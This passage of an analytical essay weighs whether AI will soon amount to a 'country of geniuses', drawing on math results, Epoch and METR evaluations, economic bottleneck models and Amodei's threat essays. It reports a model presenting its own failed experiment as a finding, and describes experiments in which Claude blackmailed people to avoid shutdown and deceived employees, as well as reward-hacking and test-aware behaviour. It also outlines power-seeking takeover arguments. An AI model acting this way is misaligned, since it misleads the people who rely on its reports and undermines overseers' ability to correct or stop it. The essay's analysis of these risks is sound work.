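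Wolf could fairly reply that people had set the question. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the hypothesis in 1999, and a model only had to settle whether it was true. But many researchers had used it as a working assumption to derive other results, so by disproving it the model did part of what Wolf says good students cannot do. The paper also cites three works on octonions, a nineteenth-century system of eight-dimensional numbers with no obvious connection to logic problems. The citations don't show how much the proof depends on those works, but they suggest the sort of link between distant fields that Wolf wanted.

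The refutation has no practical use as it stands. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's version of the method is just a plain search through every possibility until a problem reaches 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. This doesn't make the idea less original, but it shows that a brilliant result can have no effect outside mathematics.

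The second problem was the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

Lean has accepted the proof for one such sphere (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026), but the papers conclude that there are infinitely many.

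Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, called the conjecture "the last great problem of geometric topology" and was delighted to recognize part of the solution. OpenAI's papers disprove the conjecture in two ways. One uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had invented for studying four-dimensional spaces. The other uses objects called monopoles and is the one with the Lean proof. So in at least one of the proofs, the model carried out a program that people had devised.

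Someone who answers an old question with partly borrowed tools can still be a genius. When Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, he completed a program that Richard Hamilton had begun two decades earlier, and few people would deny that Perelman is a genius. A definition that excluded such people would exclude many winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

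Many of the models' contributions to mathematics are more incremental. For over a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. This is the kind of excellent work Wolf expected from a straight-A student.

Wolf also wrote in 2025 that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, which is no longer true. His main claim, that models do not choose important new questions for themselves, is consistent with these results, because people had posed each question long before.

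### Ordinary research work

Mathematics may be an unusually favorable subject for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found signs in three measures that progress had accelerated. The measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work.

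Epoch has also tried to hand its own jobs to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research projects and analyzing data. The researchers graded six models against the same requirements that employees' work has to meet. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. In the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent.

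The models met 65 percent of the requirements, but those may have been the easy ones, so this does not put them 65 percent of the way to replacing anyone. Every task would have gone back for revision if a person had handed it in. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer drew a simple one.

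*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A gap that large is good evidence for Wolf's complaint that exams miss something.

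| Test round | Best Claude model | Best OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Fable 5.1: 65% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also struggled to identify the most important findings and preferred their own output to better human work. This last problem is probably the most serious, because a model that rates its own draft highest has no reason to start over, whereas a scientist can still do great work by noticing that their first ideas are poor and trying again.

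A gifted new employee would also get some things wrong in the first week, because part of what Epoch wants is house style and unwritten habit. But any careful researcher should have caught the botched experiment. The models are also improving fast. If the two rounds are comparable, the leading score closed about half of the remaining gap in under a month. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

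METR, the evaluation group whose estimates Amodei has cited, found the same weakness with different tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test depends largely on asking a good question, so this result is some of the most direct evidence for Wolf's view. But METR used only a small number of tasks, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results, said that much more work is needed.

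### How long models can work alone

Amodei's definition of a genius requires a model to finish tasks that last hours, days or weeks. METR measures this ability with the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model may be much faster or slower.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon *t* months later will be

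27 × 2^(*t* ÷ 3.6) hours

To find when the horizon reaches a given length, one solves for *t*:

- For a 40-hour working week, *t* = 3.6 × log₂(40 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.0 months, or late January 2027.
- For a working month of 167 hours, *t* = 3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.5 months, or early September 2027.
- For a working year of 2,000 hours, *t* = 3.6 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 22 months, or the autumn of 2028.

The rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is slightly slower, doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, reaching a working month would take 11 months instead of nine or ten.

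The horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the current one anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Because the horizons double so quickly, an error of that size would shift the dates above by only about four months. A larger concern, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

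A 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success does not show that a model is reliable. If a project has five successive stages and a model has an even chance of completing each, it will complete the whole project about 3 percent of the time. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their tasks, and the horizon for 95 or 99 percent success is much shorter than 27 hours.

This matters less when someone can tell the successes from the failures. If a computer can check the answer, the model can try again, and four independent attempts at even odds have a 94 percent chance of at least one success. (Real attempts are less independent, since a model may fail at the same step every time.) If nobody can check, four attempts produce four plausible answers and no good way to choose among them. This largely explains how models can settle a famous conjecture, where the proof checker Lean rejects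 every bad proof, and still fail to plan a decent experiment. Even if models reach a month-long horizon in September 2027, a company could not necessarily leave one alone for a month with a vague instruction, as it might a trusted employee.

### How close current models are

How close current models are depends on whether one uses the standard in Amodei's essays or the lower one in his New Delhi speech.

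| Requirement | Main evidence by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Essay: can prove unsolved theorems | The two results in Lean | Yes |
| Essay: beats Nobel laureates in most fields | Strong in mathematics and programming, weak on METR's judgment tasks | No |
| Essay: does remote work better than the best humans | At most 82 percent of Epoch's employee standard | No |
| Essay: works alone for hours, days or weeks | 27 hours, half the time | Hours yes, days partly, weeks no |
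| Speech: more capable than most humans at most things | Mollick's assessment, Epoch's scores | Probably, for work on a computer |

The models probably already meet the speech's standard for individual ability. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) applied a stricter test, whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had used Fable 5.2 before its release, answered "almost". This is one user's judgment, but Epoch's results are compatible with it, because most people could not meet Epoch's employee standard either, and many would score well below 82 percent. The speech's standard also includes coordination at superhuman speed, which tests of single models cannot measure.

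By the essays' standard, current models are not geniuses, although some of their work in mathematics would make a person famous. They are still weak at choosing problems, judging their own work and noticing when something has gone wrong. Amodei expects these weaknesses to shrink as training widens, and the jump from 65 to 82 percent gives his view some support. Wolf argues that models are good at answering questions because developers reward them for it, and this explanation fits the pattern of strengths and weaknesses better. It gives no reason to think the weaknesses are permanent, and Wolf himself thought that different tests and incentives might help.

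A direct comparison would settle whether AI systems meet the lower standard. Someone could give a random sample of adults and a few leading models the same broad set of computer tasks, with the same tools, and have graders mark the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them.

For the higher standard, Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it could not have learned about, to see whether it would start asking the right questions. This is difficult because developers train models on nearly everything people have written, but they could train one only on material from before a chosen date. The other test is whether a model proposes a line of research that nobody asked it for and that specialists are still working on several years later. If one does, Wolf's objection will have failed by the standard he set in 2025.

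## The case that intelligence is not what is scarce

Several economists and computer scientists believe the world would still change slowly even if Amodei is right and data centers soon hold millions of copies of models that think as well as Nobel laureates. Most of what people want from AI also depends on things that more intelligence can't speed up much, such as experiments, construction, regulation and the habits of large organizations. Any of these can become a bottleneck, the slowest or scarcest input, which limits the pace however plentiful the other inputs are.

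### The speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

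They have since founded a nonprofit research organization, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They call those who take only the potential seriously "technological determinists", and link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. Others see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this attitude does harm too, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

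They want people to take both seriously, and they regard finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis. If clinical trials hold back new drugs, for example, the next question is how to make trials faster. They don't predict that AI will achieve little, but they expect it to achieve much more if people reform institutions, and they doubt that clever models will make such reforms unnecessary.

### Weak links

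The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a huge calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

Jones calls the slow steps "weak links", after the saying about chains. Economists describe this kind of production with the formula

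output = (Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *i* numbers the tasks, xᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and aᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Σ means the sum over all the tasks. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one task can make up for another. If ρ is 1, enough of one task fully makes up for a shortage of another. In a weak-link process ρ is below zero, so extra work on one task helps less and less if the others stay fixed. The further ρ falls below zero, the more output depends on the scarcest task alone.

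Take a research project with two equally weighted tasks, designing experiments and carrying them out. Both weights are ½, and let ρ be −1. At the start the project gets one unit of each task done, so output is (½ + ½)^(−1) = 1. AI then multiplies the amount of design work by x₁, while people carry out experiments at the old pace. Output becomes

(½ · x₁^(−1) + ½)^(−1)

| Design work (x₁) | Experiments carried out | Output |
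|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |

When design work becomes unlimited, the first term falls to zero and output is (½)^(−1), or 2, so an infinite supply of good ideas only doubles output. After that, output grows at the same rate as the project's capacity to run experiments.

The result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give Jones's rule for it: fully automating tasks that make up a share *s* of spending multiplies output by at most

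1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. If AI took over half of all work, output would double; at 90 percent it would rise tenfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so Jones thinks growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

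This is a problem for a country of geniuses that exists only in a data center. It can do any job a person could do remotely, but it needs robots or people who follow its instructions to do the rest.

Still, doubling output would be a large gain. The American economy has grown roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, and at that rate output takes about 35 years to double. If AI doubled it in ten, growth would average 7 percent a year.

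The formula gives no dates, so economists have to estimate them separately. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) start from American history. They find that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. An economy therefore gains by gradually moving tasks from people to machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of their talk that February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

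Their forecasts range widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from their paper in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in less than six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

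Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) favors a slower timeline, but stresses that Jones himself accepts AI will keep improving very rapidly. The weak-link model explains well why large gains might arrive late, but it is much less useful for predicting when, because the answer depends on how fast one assumes machines will take over the remaining tasks.

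### Research and ordinary work

Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research and development (R&D) will not produce most of AI's value. They count three of the five areas in Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as R&D (biology, neuroscience and economics). They complain that Amodei never clearly argues in the essay that using AI throughout the economy would bring high growth.

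Historically, R&D has accounted for only about 20 percent of labor productivity growth, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary of Erdil and Barnett's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. They also think research is harder to automate than it looks, because most of a researcher's tasks require more than reasoning. A researcher has to take initiative, work with images as well as text, and keep a long project coherent. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total.

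This argument is compatible with very fast growth. It mainly counts against the idea that genius is the valuable part, since millions of competent accountants and project managers would add more to the economy than millions of laureates. But it measures value by economic output, and a cure for a disease that mostly affects poor people might add little to output and still be among the best things AI ever did.

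In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model what would happen to human experts if genius became abundant. Their model has routine workers, who can only apply existing knowledge, and geniuses, who create new knowledge at a cost that rises with its distance from what is already known. While geniuses are scarce, they should mostly work at the edges of a field and leave the gaps between known answers to others. Once AI geniuses are available, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest advantage over AI. These are roughly the questions that Thomas Wolf thinks AI models cannot come up with. Agrawal and colleagues find that, in the long run, AI may completely displace routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses.

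The model is about who should do which work and does not by itself show that intelligence has stopped being scarce. Agrawal and Gans come closer to the bottleneck view in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes. They warn that an AI's solutions may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production" because of poor data, governance or human factors. Companies will therefore have to run pilots, audits and controlled comparisons to learn what works. AI could plan all of these in an afternoon, but it could not shorten a pilot that has to follow customers for six months.

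### Amodei's reply

Amodei had accepted much of this argument in 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from a little more of one input. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

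In the research project above, for example, raising the design work from one unit to two adds 0.33 to output, while raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.16.

Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can do or are needed alongside it. He also suggested ways around three of them.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible way around |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Methods that replace live animals with laboratory dishes |
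| Need for data | Physicists have many theories of particles and too little data to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator, built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead | None given |
| Constraints from humans | Laws and public fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight | Better clinical trial systems, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
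| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None, since these are absolute |

Amodei rejected both the idea that the world would change within days and the opposite extreme, that the limits are so tight that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He thinks the other inputs hold intelligence back heavily at first, and that intelligence then "increasingly routes around" them. He called the speed and order in which this happens the key question.

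Kapoor and colleagues are a little unfair to use Amodei's essay as their example of technological determinism, a view they say often ignores bottlenecks. Amodei named the bottlenecks and, like them, proposed improving clinical trials. Their criticism fits his conclusion better, since he still expected his "compressed 21st century" to take only 5 to 10 years. That leaves very little time for laws and large organizations to change.

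Both sides accept that unlimited thinking achieves little unless the other task also speeds up, but Amodei in effect expects AI to speed it up. Under the weak-link formula, output rises from 2 to 6 if better methods let the project carry out three times as many experiments, but stays at 2 if laws, budgets or the growth of cells keep the number of experiments the same. The two sides differ mainly on how soon the slow tasks will speed up, and nobody has good data on that for AI systems that do not exist yet.

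In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described the spread of AI as "extremely fast, but not instant". Even a tool as easy to install as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reaches a large food-sales company many months after it reaches start-ups, because the legal department has to review it and someone has to set it up for every employee.

Patel was not convinced and called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read all of a company's messages in minutes and every copy can share what the others know. Hiring people is slow and risky, yet employers pay them more than $50 trillion a year. If a model could do the same work, companies would have strong reasons to adopt it quickly.

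This is a good argument against blaming institutions for every delay. Some of the slow adoption in early 2026 probably reflected the weaknesses that Epoch AI later measured, such as the models' poor judgment of their own work. But the argument doesn't explain delays that would affect even a perfect employee, like the wait for a building permit.

Amodei mentioned none of the five limits in his New Delhi keynote. He warned that the speed of change could cause disruption, but did not say that anything might slow down the benefits.

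### The evidence from software

Patel also asked where all the new software was. If AI makes programmers much faster, there should be many useful programs that would not otherwise exist, and he saw no sign of them. Software is a good test of the bottleneck view because programmers adopted AI early and the websites they use record every stage of their work.

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest of these websites. They tracked work through four stages: lines of code, commits (saved bundles of related changes), pull requests (requests for colleagues to review and accept a change), and releases (packaged versions of a program). They looked at three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three.

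| Stage | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, which are what people can use, rose by only 30 percent. The effect on releases also differed greatly between tools. Releases rose by 29 percent among developers who adopted Claude Code, but the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero.

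To get these figures, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They did not compare developers within the same year because many apparent non-adopters might have been using AI privately. They ran the same test on two programming tools that don't use AI and found much smaller effects, which suggests that the method does not produce large gains by itself. But developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they began an ambitious project. The study also covers only public code, and the figures for releases come from the minority of developers who had already been releasing software. It is better evidence that gains shrink along the chain than of their exact size.

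The weak-link formula fits this pattern with ρ at about −3, which makes it even harder for one task to replace another than in the worked example. Demirer and colleagues estimated this from autocomplete alone, because it helps at only one stage, the writing of code. At each later stage, they found, the work handed on from the stage before has a weight of about 0.75. With those values, unlimited free code would pass through the five later stages and raise releases by

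(1 − 0.75⁵)^(−1/3) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

The measured effect of autocomplete on releases was about 10 percent, so by this calculation autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

Agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by about 20 percent, which is more than this ceiling allows, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing and explaining changes for review. When Demirer and colleagues assumed that these agents only wrote code, their predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two-thirds too low. They call their model highly stylized, and it leaves out the possibility that programmers spend the time they save on other stages. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for Amodei's claim that AI finds ways around bottlenecks, because in about three years the tools had moved from one stage of the work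 to several.

Software use is harder to speed up than software production. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's store and among Chrome extensions, and more mildly in Google's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. This may be because the extra apps are poor or because people need longer to find the good ones, and the data don't show which.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. Output hardly changed when the order went out, but over ten months the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used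 AI and kept rising with practice.

He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, which removes lasting differences in talent, and put the gain from AI by April 2026 at 72 percent. This comparison doesn't remove the effects of other changes at the company, and the estimate fell to 46 percent when they allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Two stricter methods gave estimates of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They describe their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. The gain in the company's older code was small and statistically uncertain.

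The doubling is consistent with the 30 percent for releases. A pull request comes in the middle of the chain, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains, and He and colleagues did not measure whether customers got anything more valuable. Both studies end in spring 2026, before the strongest current models appeared.

At this company the new bottleneck was review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by having AI do the checking. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that programmers later undid did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss many security flaws and faults that take years to cause trouble.

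A company can thus get around a bottleneck by doing less of the slow task, which does little harm unless the task turns out to have been necessary. Jones notes that weak links can hasten AI's harms while delaying its benefits, because damage to one link can be enough to break the chain. His example is someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

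## The case that such a country would be a threat

On 26 January 2026, just over three weeks before the New Delhi speech, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay in which he presents the country of geniuses mainly as a danger. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world. They can take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else can take. He thinks a competent official would probably call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

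The size of the population matters little to the argument, because an adviser would have the same worries about 10 million geniuses as about 100 million. Amodei gave the smaller figure to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, a few months after his 2024 essay, and the larger one in his June 2026 essay on policy.

### The adviser's five questions

Amodei gives the adviser five questions to ask about the new country. The three risks he named in New Delhi cover most of the same concerns.

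| The adviser's question | What Amodei fears | Risk named in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| What are the country's aims? | It is hostile and dominates the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing | Autonomous behavior of AI models |
| Could someone use its people to cause destruction? | A terrorist or lone attacker gets expert help with a biological weapon | Misuse by individuals |
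| Could someone use it to seize power? | A dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" gains lasting control | Misuse by governments |
| What would it do to the economy, even if it were peaceful? | Mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth | Economic displacement |
| What else would such rapid change upset? | Risky changes to human biology, unhealthy dependence on AI, a loss of purpose | None |

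The speech mentioned neither the indirect effects in the last row nor companies seizing power. Most of Amodei's warning in New Delhi was about economic disruption, while more than half of the essay is about security.

In discussing destruction, Amodei supposes that the geniuses are "a country of mercenaries" who obey whoever hires them. Today, people who could make a biological weapon usually have long training, a career and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill. AI could give them that skill. Amodei reports that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

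Amodei thinks the best objection is that few such people would have the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI to guide them. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he calls this "very flimsy protection", because a single patient attacker could kill millions. The need for biological material should also make an attack harder, but he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He wants governments to tighten this bottleneck by requiring companies to screen such orders.

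His argument about seizing power is probably the most convincing of the five. A dictator needs soldiers, police and informers to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Fully autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that check, in democracies as well as dictatorships. The argument holds even if AI has no aims of its own and cannot outthink every Nobel laureate, as long as it can do these people's work.

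Amodei sees a similar problem in the economy. He predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Besides lost income, he worries that if AI did most citizens' work, they could lose the influence they have because governments depend on that work. Wealth is already very concentrated. By Amodei's figures, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American output, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion in January 2026.

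### Geniuses without bodies

Amodei writes that if the country chose to take over the world, it would have "a fairly good shot". He thinks the best possible counterargument is that the geniuses have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. They could also manipulate or pay people to act for them, since people already do a great deal on behalf of someone they have never met.

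Paying people is the strongest part of this answer because it needs no new technology. An executive can run a factory for years without visiting it. The part about robots is weaker, at least over a few years. If cell growth and permits would delay a cure for cancer, then the supply of parts and the construction of factories would delay a robot army. The economists' case about bottlenecks, if it is right, applies to harms as well as benefits. If AI can instead find ways around bottlenecks, an AI with bad intentions could probably do so too.

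Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would be a disaster, but it would fall far short of giving the agents control of the world.

Because they have no bodies, the geniuses would also have a weakness that no human country has. People could cut the power to their data center if they noticed the danger in time and the copies had not already spread to other machines.

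### Would it want power?

Whether AI systems would try to take over is a harder question than whether they could. Amodei places himself between people who think disaster is nearly certain and people who see no such danger.

Amodei names Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as an example of the second view. He says its supporters reason that developers train models to do what people ask, so a model has no more reason to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei attributes this argument to LeCun in a footnote, as his "understanding" of LeCun's position, so LeCun might not defend this version.

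Amodei rejects the view that AI models will only do what people ask, because they already do things nobody asked for. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude received training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge. Models from other leading developers often did the same. In 2026, models from several companies also attacked real computer systems outside the tests they were taking.

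Critics of the laboratory experiments say that researchers set up situations in which bad behavior was the logical response. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps by accident. In a case he describes from real training environments, developers told Claude not to cheat on its tasks. Claude cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic fixed this with a simple but counterintuitive change, telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped reveal flaws in the environments.

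At the other extreme are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The usual argument for near-certain disaster, as Amodei gives it, has three steps:

1. Developers train a model to reach many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug.
2. Gaining power helps with almost all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general.
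3. Once it is capable enough, it takes power from people.

Amodei thinks people who reason this way mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he distrusts neat predictions about what training will produce. He also thinks the argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

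A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that Amodei calls this single-mindedness a "hidden assumption" when it is "a carefully argued conclusion", and adds that complicated motives can still produce single-minded behavior. The reply is fair, because Amodei himself says that models become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. The muddled motives of today's models are therefore limited evidence about a model that can work toward one goal for weeks. But the reply does not show that the goal would be power.

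Amodei himself relies on much weaker assumptions. He argues that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, that some of these behaviors will persist, and that some of those will be destructive. He calls the danger real but not inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles".

Amodei doubts that well-behaved AI systems would restrain the others the way people restrain one another, because AI companies use similar methods that could all fail in the same way. His comparison with a human population is weakest here, since 50 million copies of one model might all share a flaw, unlike 50 million people, who would disagree about almost everything. Testing may not find the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized during some safety tests that it was being tested, and a test model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered its beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it.

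### What the word "country" implies

The image also has political effects, because a country with superior minds sounds like a foreign power, and the natural response to a rising one is to build up one's own strength. Amodei encourages this reading. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI by securing the supply of chips, building quickly and keeping key equipment from its adversaries.

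In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that of 100 million geniuses, 10 million each could work on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. He thinks a nation just three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves, deny them to their adversaries and defend one another, while making their coalition attractive enough that the whole world might eventually join.

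A Chinese official who believed this would have strong reason to speed up, as would an official in any other country outside the coalition. Amodei could reply that China's government was very likely going to pursue AI anyway, and that the chip restrictions give democracies time to be careful. But his argument also makes restraint harder, because nobody wants to slow down if three years decides which side has the military advantage. In January he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would struggle to restrain it at all, and his comparison with the Marines makes AI look even more valuable.

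A company will train the model, rent out copies of it and collect the money. The word "country" obscures this ownership, as does the idea that the geniuses will simply materialize "somewhere in the world". The arrangement would look more like a staffing agency with 50 million nearly identical contractors than a foreign state. A government can't send inspectors into a foreign state without its consent, but it can require an audit of a company on its own soil. Amodei's June proposals rely on this kind of authority. He compares AI models to airplanes and wants outside testing of the most powerful ones, with government power to block their release.

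Amodei does discuss the owners. In January he ranked AI companies fourth among those most likely to misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He found it "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company", but noted that such companies control the data centers and could influence many millions of users. He suggested that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware in private or use their products for propaganda. By June he was comparing them with the East India Company, a business that took on the powers of a state, and he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI.

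In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) draws the harsher conclusion that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough" to stop trusting him with so much power. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. The checks Amodei offers on his own company include its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. For someone with Karpf's concerns, a check that Anthropic set up for itself is a poor substitute for one imposed by law.

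### From "untenable" to slowing down

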